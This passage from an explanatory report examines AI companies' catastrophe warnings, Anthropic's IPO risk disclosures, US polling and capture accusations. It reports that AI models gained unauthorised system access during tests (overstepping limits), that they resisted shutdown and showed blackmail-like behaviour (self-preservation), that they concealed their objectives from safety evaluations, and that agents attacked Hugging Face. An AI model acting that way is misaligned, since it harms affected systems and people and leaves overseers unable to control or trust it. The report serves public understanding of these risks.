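| Musk founds xAI while calling for a pause | None from the pause he asked for | Moderate evidence against |

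## What do the companies tell investors about catastrophe?

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026, less than seven weeks after Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger loses some credibility if he is wrong, but people who bought the shares can sue if a sentence in the S-1 is misleading. The State of AI, an industry publication, argued in September that talking about extinction had carried unusually few consequences for Anthropic, and that the company would soon have to describe the risks in a document that its officers and directors sign.

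### Who answers for an S-1

Anthropic sent a confidential draft of its S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, on 1 June. An S-1 contains the prospectus, which describes the company and its shares to possible buyers. SEC staff check whether a company has disclosed what investors need to know, but they don't judge whether the shares are a good purchase.

The main threat of punishment comes from Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Investors can sue over an untrue statement of an important fact, or over an omission that makes the document misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or, in most cases, that they relied on the statement. The company is liable even for an innocent mistake, while its directors, the officers who sign the document and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they took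 reasonable care.

Suppose a company sold a billion shares at $80 each, and the price then fell to $50 because the company had concealed a serious accident. Investors who bought in the offering could claim $30 a share, or up to $30 billion in total.

This liability discourages companies from hiding dangers but hardly discourages them from exaggerating, because investors rarely sue over a warning that didn't come true. Specific warnings also protect a company if its forecasts turn out to be too hopeful, because a court is less likely to find the forecasts misleading if the warnings accompanied them. Lawyers therefore include almost every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

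A warning about human extinction in an S-1 is poor evidence of what a company's directors believe. Directors who feared extinction would probably include one, but so might directors who thought the idea silly, if enough well-known people took it seriously.

The length of a company's risk factors is also a poor guide to catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in the filing Facebook (now Meta) made before going public in 2012. But Mills also counts 50,400 for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, a technology hardly anyone expects to end humanity. Since 2020 the SEC has tried to discourage long lists by requiring a short summary when the risk factors exceed 15 pages, but Anthropic's still fill about 94.

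The most informative passages are often those about the past, because lawyers can easily add imaginary dangers but have no reason to invent an accident. The federal appeals court that covers California also ruled, in cases against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023, that a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

### What Anthropic disclosed

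According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also reports that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down.

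In its SEC filing, Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" and writes that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people make chemical or biological weapons (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

Other warnings concern problems Anthropic may fail to notice. Nolan reports that the company's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". If models learn to hide their faults from a test, their scores improve while the faults remain, and the company would wrongly become more confident in them.

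Anthropic also increasingly relies on the same models to write its code and do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could spoil that work or introduce weaknesses into its successors. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) reprints the company's warnings that flaws could compound "across successive versions of Claude models" and that it may not identify a significant acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred". METR's disagreement with Anthropic over whether AI had already doubled the speed of the company's research suggests that this difficulty in identifying acceleration already exists.

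Mills also found an admission that commercial success depends on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may therefore "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Coxon had a similar fear when he resigned.

Anthropic also warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Insurers can pay for a house fire with premiums from customers whose houses didn't burn, but they can't spread the cost of a disaster that strikes everyone at once. The victims would bear any uninsured losses that Anthropic itself couldn't pay.

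Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's IPO filing presents every harm only as a possible cost to the company. He finds one passing mention of people relying on AI too much, and none of workers losing their skills. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. This objection would apply to any prospectus, because the purpose of a prospectus is to tell investors how they could lose money. But he has a further argument against Anthropic in particular, because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against the public's.

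Extinction fits especially badly into this kind of document. Unlike a data breach at Anthropic, it would not hurt the company's shareholders more than other companies' shareholders, and no shareholders would be left to compensate.

### "Concerns have been raised"

Anthropic warns of extinction in a single sentence, which ABC News prints in full. The company says concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers", as well as by regulators, policymakers and people in the industry. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic says the danger is greatest if people misuse the systems, turn them into weapons or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

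The passive voice is convenient here because the sentence would be true even if every director thought Hubinger was wrong. After his post, nobody could deny that someone at Anthropic had raised concerns. Writing "We believe AI could kill everyone" would have been riskier. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that an opinion in a registration document can be grounds for a lawsuit if the company doesn't sincerely hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. A plain statement of belief would also lead investors to ask how likely the directors thought extinction was and when they thought it might happen.

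The condition about safeguards softens the warning further by making extinction sound like the result of failing to take known precautions. Hubinger worries that nobody yet knows what precautions would work on a superintelligent system.

| Subject | What people said in September | What Anthropic wrote in the S-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Hubinger: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", with a chance above 10% within a decade | "Concerns have been raised", with no probability or date |
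| Controlling superintelligence | Hubinger: no plan yet, and "not clearly on track" | Abilities may advance faster than safety measures |
| Competition | Coxon: a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" | The need for the best models could conflict with safety practices |
| Biological weapons | Amodei: governments should agree not to let AI build them | Anthropic's best models already have abilities that could help someone make them |

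The filing is weaker on extinction and superintelligence than the staff's statements, but not on biological weapons. There, Anthropic says in its own voice that the danger from its models has already begun.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". In his reading, it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, so it treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Much of the press had the opposite impression. Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" and says no other company in modern history has gone to such extremes. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) calls the disclosures "unusually exhaustive".

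Both readings are reasonable, because Mills is comparing the filing with other companies' filings and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic's own people say. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging the marketing explanation. If Anthropic believed that talk of extinction attracts investors, we might expect more of it in the filing, which was written for investors. Instead, the filing describes the risk in much drier terms than the company's own employee had used in his post.

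Defenders of the marketing explanation can argue that lawyers write the risk factors and that the selling happens elsewhere in the prospectus. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes a letter in which the founders tell prospective shareholders that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they founded Anthropic largely to help the world gain the benefits and avoid the dangers. Ortutay considers the combination of AI's enormous risk and enormous potential to be in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The letter supports a mild version of the marketing explanation, in which the company advertises its carefulness more than its product's destructive power.

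Some people found even the lawyers' dry sentence overblown. When Reuters reported the draft's wording in late September, the blogger Reece (2026) responded "Yawn" and put the risk to humanity at 0%.

### Slowing down and speeding up

Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier AI development by itself. It will admit outside evaluators, but it expects any further steps to involve the whole industry. This is consistent with its support in June for a globally coordinated slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that this support came days after Anthropic submitted its draft.

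It is harder to reconcile with Amodei's promise at the UN in September to "slow down as much as necessary". The two are compatible, because holding back one unsafe model is different from slowing progress in general. But Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety, which would be odd if the company expected to give up a lot. A long pause could cost shareholders billions, and they could sue if the company hadn't warned them. Either Anthropic doesn't expect such a pause, or its lawyers thought the more general warnings were enough. The S-1 deserves more weight than the speech in predicting what Anthropic will do, because investors can sue over the filing much more easily.

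Anthropic's filing is more definite about AI speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz, the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. Yet it also warns, in a passage Ortutay quotes, that AI's contribution to research could push progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

A few weeks later Amodei asked for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The limit would restrict a plan his company had just called essential, so the request is less self-serving than most. But Anthropic would give up less than it seems, because the law would also bind its rivals.

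### The cost of speaking up

Anthropic's lawyers also listed the company's warnings among the risks to its business. Its positions on regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to a passage reprinted in Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026). Officials might investigate the company, apply rules to it that they don't apply to competitors, or treat it worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes the company's fear of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted". Anthropic doesn't name President Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". The company says it expects to continue its advocacy.

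Some of these warnings are routine. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that companies often warn investors about changes in government policy, especially if they work for the government. But Anthropic also writes that its positions and its executives' statements "have attracted" criticism from influential politicians, and that criticism is on the public record. The company was still in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain label when it filed.

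According to Chakravorti, Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". If someone used Claude to cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers could quote years of Amodei's essays to show that the company had foreseen it. They would have less to quote if he had always dismissed the danger.

All this counts against the simplest form of the marketing explanation, in which warnings do a company no harm. It doesn't prove that warnings are unprofitable overall, because a list of risks would not include customers or recruits drawn to Anthropic by its reputation for caution. Ortutay reports that the company courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety.

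Anthropic also warns in the filing that a serious accident involving any frontier AI could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation, "even if our own models do not cause such harm". The company would therefore gain something from safer competitors even if its leaders cared only about money.

### SpaceX, OpenAI and the older companies

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, went public in June. Ortutay counts 38 pages of risk factors in its filing of more than 250 pages, and they have to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. If Mills is right that no company had gone as far as Anthropic in warning investors, SpaceX told its investors less about the end of humanity than Musk has told the public. So neither a warning in a filing nor the lack of one reliably shows what a company's leader believes.

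OpenAI's prospectus is not yet public. Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs employee who writes an AI newsletter, notes that OpenAI had filed by June but that observers now expect it to list next year. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how each company's lawyers would word a risk factor about the end of civilisation. OpenAI's lawyers can now copy a close competitor's disclosure, and they would find it awkward to leave the danger out. A similar sentence from OpenAI would therefore tell us very little, and much less than a probability, a date or a statement beginning "we believe".

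In recent years, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta have all warned about AI in the risk factors of their annual reports, mostly citing flawed or harmful output, lawsuits, new regulation and damage to their reputations. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023, and that the most common was harm to their reputation.

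Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kevin Scott of Microsoft both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Their employers can reasonably argue that a risk factor has to matter to the company's own shareholders, and that most of their income comes from other businesses, such as advertising and office software. Anthropic has no such business, so anything that threatens frontier AI threatens nearly all of its revenue. That difference could explain much of the gap between the companies' filings, even if their executives were equally afraid.

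## Does the public believe the warnings, and does it trust those who give them?

Most people hear about the danger of AI from the news rather than from documents like Anthropic's S-1. Several polls of Americans in September 2026 measured three things that are easy to confuse: whether people think AI could destroy humanity, whether they think the executives who say so mean it, and whether they trust those executives. A person might believe that AI could kill everyone and that Dario Amodei is honestly afraid of it, yet trust him less because he sells AI despite that fear.

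### What the polls of autumn 2026 found

Politico published its poll four days after Amodei's call to slow down. Its figures below come from The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Quinnipiac University reported its poll results on 30 September in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC released on 8 October.

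| Poll | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico | Why AI leaders warn that it could kill humanity | About half: they genuinely believe it. 26%: to make their products seem powerful or important |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
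| Quinnipiac | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In a Politico poll, about half of respondents said AI leaders were sincere in their warnings, 26% called the warnings marketing, and roughly a quarter chose neither answer. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded from the 26% figure that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". But only about half called the leaders sincere, and even they could think that Amodei means what he says and is wrong. Politico's separate question about the risk is better evidence that people fear the technology, since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 22% saw a very small one or none.

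It is hard to tell how strong this fear is, because "moderate" could mean a chance of 1% or 40%, and it is hard to rule out that future AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a lower figure for a more demanding question. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument in late May and early June, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. A voter who agreed with Evan Hubinger that the chance is a little over 10% could call the risk significant without thinking extinction likely.

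Only 6% of those voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Some of them may feel helpless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who worries about losing his job to self-driving trucks, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Others had probably hardly thought about the question before the pollster asked it, and opinions like that have little effect on how people vote.

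Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose from. In Politico's poll, 48% agreed that AI is "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac University gave people four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many who chose a pause in Politico's poll might have preferred a slowdown if offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most of those polled worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

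Supporters of both parties are concerned, Democrats more so than Republicans. Of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. The gap was wider in the AP-NORC poll, where about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

### Did the warnings change people's minds?

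The public seems to have been worried about AI before the warnings of September, since polls from earlier in the year mostly show similar results. In February, 63% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, according to *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in September was 64%.

The two questions weren't quite the same. Pew's results include 16% who were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers cover almost everyone. If we leave out Pew's unsure respondents, 75% of the rest thought in February that AI was moving too quickly, compared with 65% of AP-NORC's respondents in September. This makes a hidden rise in alarm less likely, but it doesn't mean that people became calmer, because those who are unsure may choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer. In May, the figure was 71% in an Economist/YouGov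 poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

Quinnipiac's polls allow a cleaner comparison because they repeated a question. The March poll of 1,397 adults, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September 53% did, a difference well within the margin of error. The large change came earlier, as only 44% gave that answer in April 2025.

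*Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) found the same worsening of opinion about AI before the September warnings. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good had fallen from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then risen to 39%, nearly its 2023 level.

Many Americans also already distrusted businesses' use of AI. Only 27% told Gallup they trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. In March, 76% told Quinnipiac University that businesses weren't open enough about their use of AI. These questions cover every business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so we can't compare the results with September's figure for AI company leaders to tell whether trust in those leaders fell.

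The warnings therefore seem to have reached a public that was already uneasy about AI and suspicious of the people selling it. They could still have had a larger effect than the totals suggest, because shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed near 46% overall, but fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

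The comparisons also provide little evidence about views on extinction in particular. In Politico's poll, 37% saw a significant or almost certain risk, compared with 27% who told The Argument in early summer that extinction was likely, but the questions were too different for the gap to show a change. And company leaders had been giving warnings long before September, so earlier warnings may have helped create the unease that pollsters found in February and March.

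Nearly all of these data are American, and Americans are unusually worried about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The question was about AI in general, not extinction, but the difference suggests that people in other countries may not respond to warnings from AI leaders in San Francisco as Americans do.

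### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics of the warnings care less about whether executives are sincere than about how the warnings affect public debate. Attention is limited, so a newspaper that gives its front page to superintelligence can't give it to a town whose electricity bills have risen because of a data centre, and a legislator who spends a hearing on runaway machines has less time for faulty software that denies people benefits. The people already harmed by AI are often poorer and less famous than the executives who warn of extinction, so they are likely to get less attention. The warnings also let executives talk about a future danger they may be able to prevent instead of present harm for which they could be responsible.

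In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that the warnings draw attention away from the harms of data centres and AI weapons. Sarah Shoker makes a similar objection about military AI, and a 2023 *Nature* editorial called on people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI poses risks today.

*Big bang, low bar* gives a reasonable reply to the editorial, even if attention is limited. It argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. On this view, people who want less talk of extinction have to show that the risk is tiny, not just that other harms are more certain. But this is an argument about what deserves attention, and it doesn't show whether one danger actually takes attention from the other.

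*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the criticism into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made people both more interested in AI and more worried about it. Another step is that companies use distant risks to steer the discussion, but they also talk a good deal about immediate harms because those can damage their brands.

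Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the criticism in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first and third included only Americans, while half of the 3,000 people in the second were British. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the items would be similar in style and differ only in subject. They then randomly divided people into four groups. One read five items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

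Afterwards, everyone rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be. If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group. The table gives the average difference between those two groups.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
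| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause such a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't make people think AI less capable of immediate harm, and in the first study they made people think it more capable. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for the results that could look significant by chance. After the correction, only the two rises in the top row and the first study's +0.18 remained significant.

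The fall of 0.42 in the second study favours the critics most, and it only just missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check such results, and the fall did not reappear. The third study's published figures imply that the true effect there was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, which is consistent with a slight distraction but not with one as large as 0.42. The third study wasn't an exact copy of the second, because its participants rated every statement rather than only one of each kind.

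People in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Americans had similar priorities in autumn 2026. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers, so most people evidently don't feel they have to choose between the two.

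The evidence is fairly strong that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals care less about present harms, at least in the short term. But the critics are also concerned about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results don't show what happens to research funding, expert time and regulators' attention. Dividing attention between two issues is harder for a committee that has to schedule hearings than for a reader. Testing that part of the criticism would require studying how officials and funders spend their time and money.

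### What a warning does to the people who hear it

Other experiments suggest that a longer or more forceful warning can change opinions quickly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers, and found little or no immediate effect. But it also asked 97 people for their views before and after they read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks.

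These readers came away with a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The data fit a change about 147,000 times better for AI's effect on society and about 37 times better for confidence in testing. The results were inconclusive on whether people would lose control of AI, the subject closest to the executives' warnings.

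The result about testing, if it holds, would matter to companies that ask the public to support safety tests, because a frightening warning might weaken people's faith in those tests. But the readers answered different questions about testing before and after, so the second set may simply have prompted more doubt. The result about society is more reliable because the question was the same both times.

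A public event at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had a larger effect. It included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), attendees' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The 89 people who answered both surveys had chosen to attend and were already far more worried than the public, so their answers are weak evidence of how most people would react. But the results are consistent with the idea that warnings work best on people who haven't heard the arguments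 before.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

None of these experiments shows whether a warning is more convincing when it comes from a chief executive. To find out, researchers would have to give everyone the same warning and randomly vary the name attached to it. Nobody seems to have published such a test with AI executives.

The closest evidence comes from Engagious, a research firm that tests political messages. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to record their reactions as they heard a message. The July message told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, who run the companies, were warning of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

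By August the details of the attack on Hugging Face had come out, and Engagious replaced the three men in the script with the story of the attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

This is weak evidence that incidents persuade people and executives don't, because the groups were small, the participants were not randomly assigned to the two scripts, and the firm had changed other parts of the script as well. In August it admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Still, the result makes sense, because listeners have to rely on an executive's judgement about the future, whereas they can judge an account of a break-in for themselves.

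Participants in July supported all six safety policies the firm tested, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so the conservatives' reaction wasn't a general refusal to worry about AI. The August message raised jobs, data centres and harm to children before extinction. In these groups at least, concern about present harms seems to have helped people take future ones seriously, the opposite of what the distraction criticism predicts.

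### Believing people without trusting them

Many Americans accept the warning but distrust the people who give it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders. Because those shares add up to 147%, at least 47% of the adults polled must have held both views.

Polls by Politico and Quinnipiac found that about half of Americans thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, and that 74% didn't trust those leaders. If the two polls sampled much the same public, at least about 24% thought the leaders were sincere but didn't trust them.

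People can consistently believe a warning about AI and distrust the company leaders who give it. Believing a warning means accepting one statement, while trusting leaders means relying on them to behave well in situations we can't see, which requires them to be honest, competent and concerned for our interests. A patient can believe a surgeon who says an operation is dangerous and still want a different surgeon. People may also believe a warning because they distrust the speaker. If a tobacco executive admits that cigarettes kill, we find the admission convincing because we expect a tobacco executive to deny it. People who think that fear sells AI will not see an AI executive's warning as this kind of admission.

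Many people also think the companies have mixed motives. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of Americans thought AI companies wanted to give themselves more power and 71% thought they wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so about half the public or more must have believed both. This view is more subtle than either the marketing explanation or the claim that the executives are simply worried.

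Fear of AI and trust in AI companies are also linked to different views on what governments should do. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined the two separately, using a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. People who saw more risk tended to favour slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems, while those who trusted AI companies more tended to oppose restrictions. The survey can't show that either attitude caused the other. But if both affect policy views, a company that frightens people without earning their trust will increase support for strict rules. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, as we would expect from a public that is both worried and distrustful.

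A company that follows its warning with a promise to be careful is asking for trust that most people are unwilling to give it. More speeches are unlikely to help, but actions may do better. Slingshot Strategies, a research firm, asked 1,087 adults in spring 2026 to describe their views of AI in their own words. It reports in *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* that supporters of both parties praised Anthropic's refusal to give in to the Pentagon. Some respondents counted the Pentagon's punishment in the company's favour. One wrote that "Anthropic should get a medal". Those who had heard of the dispute were responding to a sacrifice by the company, though we can't tell from such remarks how many people had heard of it.

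If the focus groups are a good guide, OpenAI's account of its agents attacking Hugging Face did more to convince people of the danger than anything Altman had said, but it also described OpenAI's own failure. A company that reports its accidents promptly and in full may make its warnings more believable while giving people new reasons to distrust it. Hiding an accident that later came out would presumably make people distrust it even more.

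Independent checks avoid part of this difficulty, because people who trust the inspector don't have to trust the company. But there is no obvious inspector whom most Americans trust. About four in ten told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it. Some of the liberals in the August focus groups supported every rule they heard about but expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly.

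## Do the companies call for regulation in order to shut out rivals?

Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards. According to the capture explanation, the largest AI companies also want these standards, because smaller competitors would struggle to comply.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern now called regulatory capture. He thought an industry with enough political influence would ask the state to keep new competitors out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States and had not allowed any new major carriers since 1938. He also expected industries to ask for help against substitutes, as butter producers did against margarine.

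Warnings of AI catastrophe can justify licences, tests and security rules, which may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If the rules cost $25 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.05% of its revenue on them at that rate, while a startup with annual revenue of $50 million would spend half. OpenAI and Anthropic would also gain from limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these compete with the models they charge for.

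An industry can also capture its regulator by weakening the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. If AI companies weaken the rules governments propose, they have influence, but the capture explanation predicts that they would use it to get rules that shut out rivals.

### The accusation and its authors

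In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. He wrote that if campaigns based on fear succeeded, a few companies would end up controlling AI. Meta was then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, so it had a commercial interest in the argument too.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team and now teaches and invests in AI, said the same month that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. A few months earlier, in *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) had relayed a different argument, that regulators who worry about AI launching nuclear weapons have less time for rules on privacy and competition, which technology companies would like less. By this argument, the companies use fear to avoid regulation. Both arguments could be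 true of different rules, but someone who uses both should say which rules they mean. Otherwise, any lobbying position will seem to confirm that the companies are using fear to serve their own interests.

The best-known exchange took place in October 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, wrote in an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. He described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also claimed that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem"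 (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that a week later Amodei published a rebuttal and Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI, defended Anthropic. Amodei said that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. This only partly answers the accusation, because the startups that buy Claude are mostly not the ones that want to compete with it.

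Sacks's claim about the states is exaggerated. Legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, and Anthropic had endorsed California's main AI safety bill only a month before. New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June without Anthropic's endorsement. But Sacks had a reasonable point about the burden, since a company with a large legal department would cope better with fifty different state laws than one with a single lawyer.

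In September 2026, Chamath Palihapitiya criticized the call to slow down, charging that Amodei wanted to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. In one respect, a slowdown would make power less concentrated, since competitors could use it to catch up with the leaders.

### What the companies asked for, and what they did when offered it

If the capture explanation is right, large companies should support strict rules when legislators propose them, especially rules that are hard for small companies to follow. This can be checked against lobbying records. The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic up to August 2026.

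| Debate | Company | Stated position | Lobbying position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearing, 2023 | OpenAI | An agency should license the most powerful models | By 2025 Altman opposed required government approval before release | No licensing law |
| EU AI Act, 2022–24 | OpenAI | AI needs global regulation | General-purpose models should not count as "high risk" by default | The EU gave such models separate, lighter duties |
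| California's SB 1047, 2024 | OpenAI | Supports federal safety rules | Opposed the bill | The governor vetoed it |
| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Companies lack enough incentive to manage catastrophic risk | Support only if amended, then cautiously favourable | Legislators accepted many amendments before the veto |
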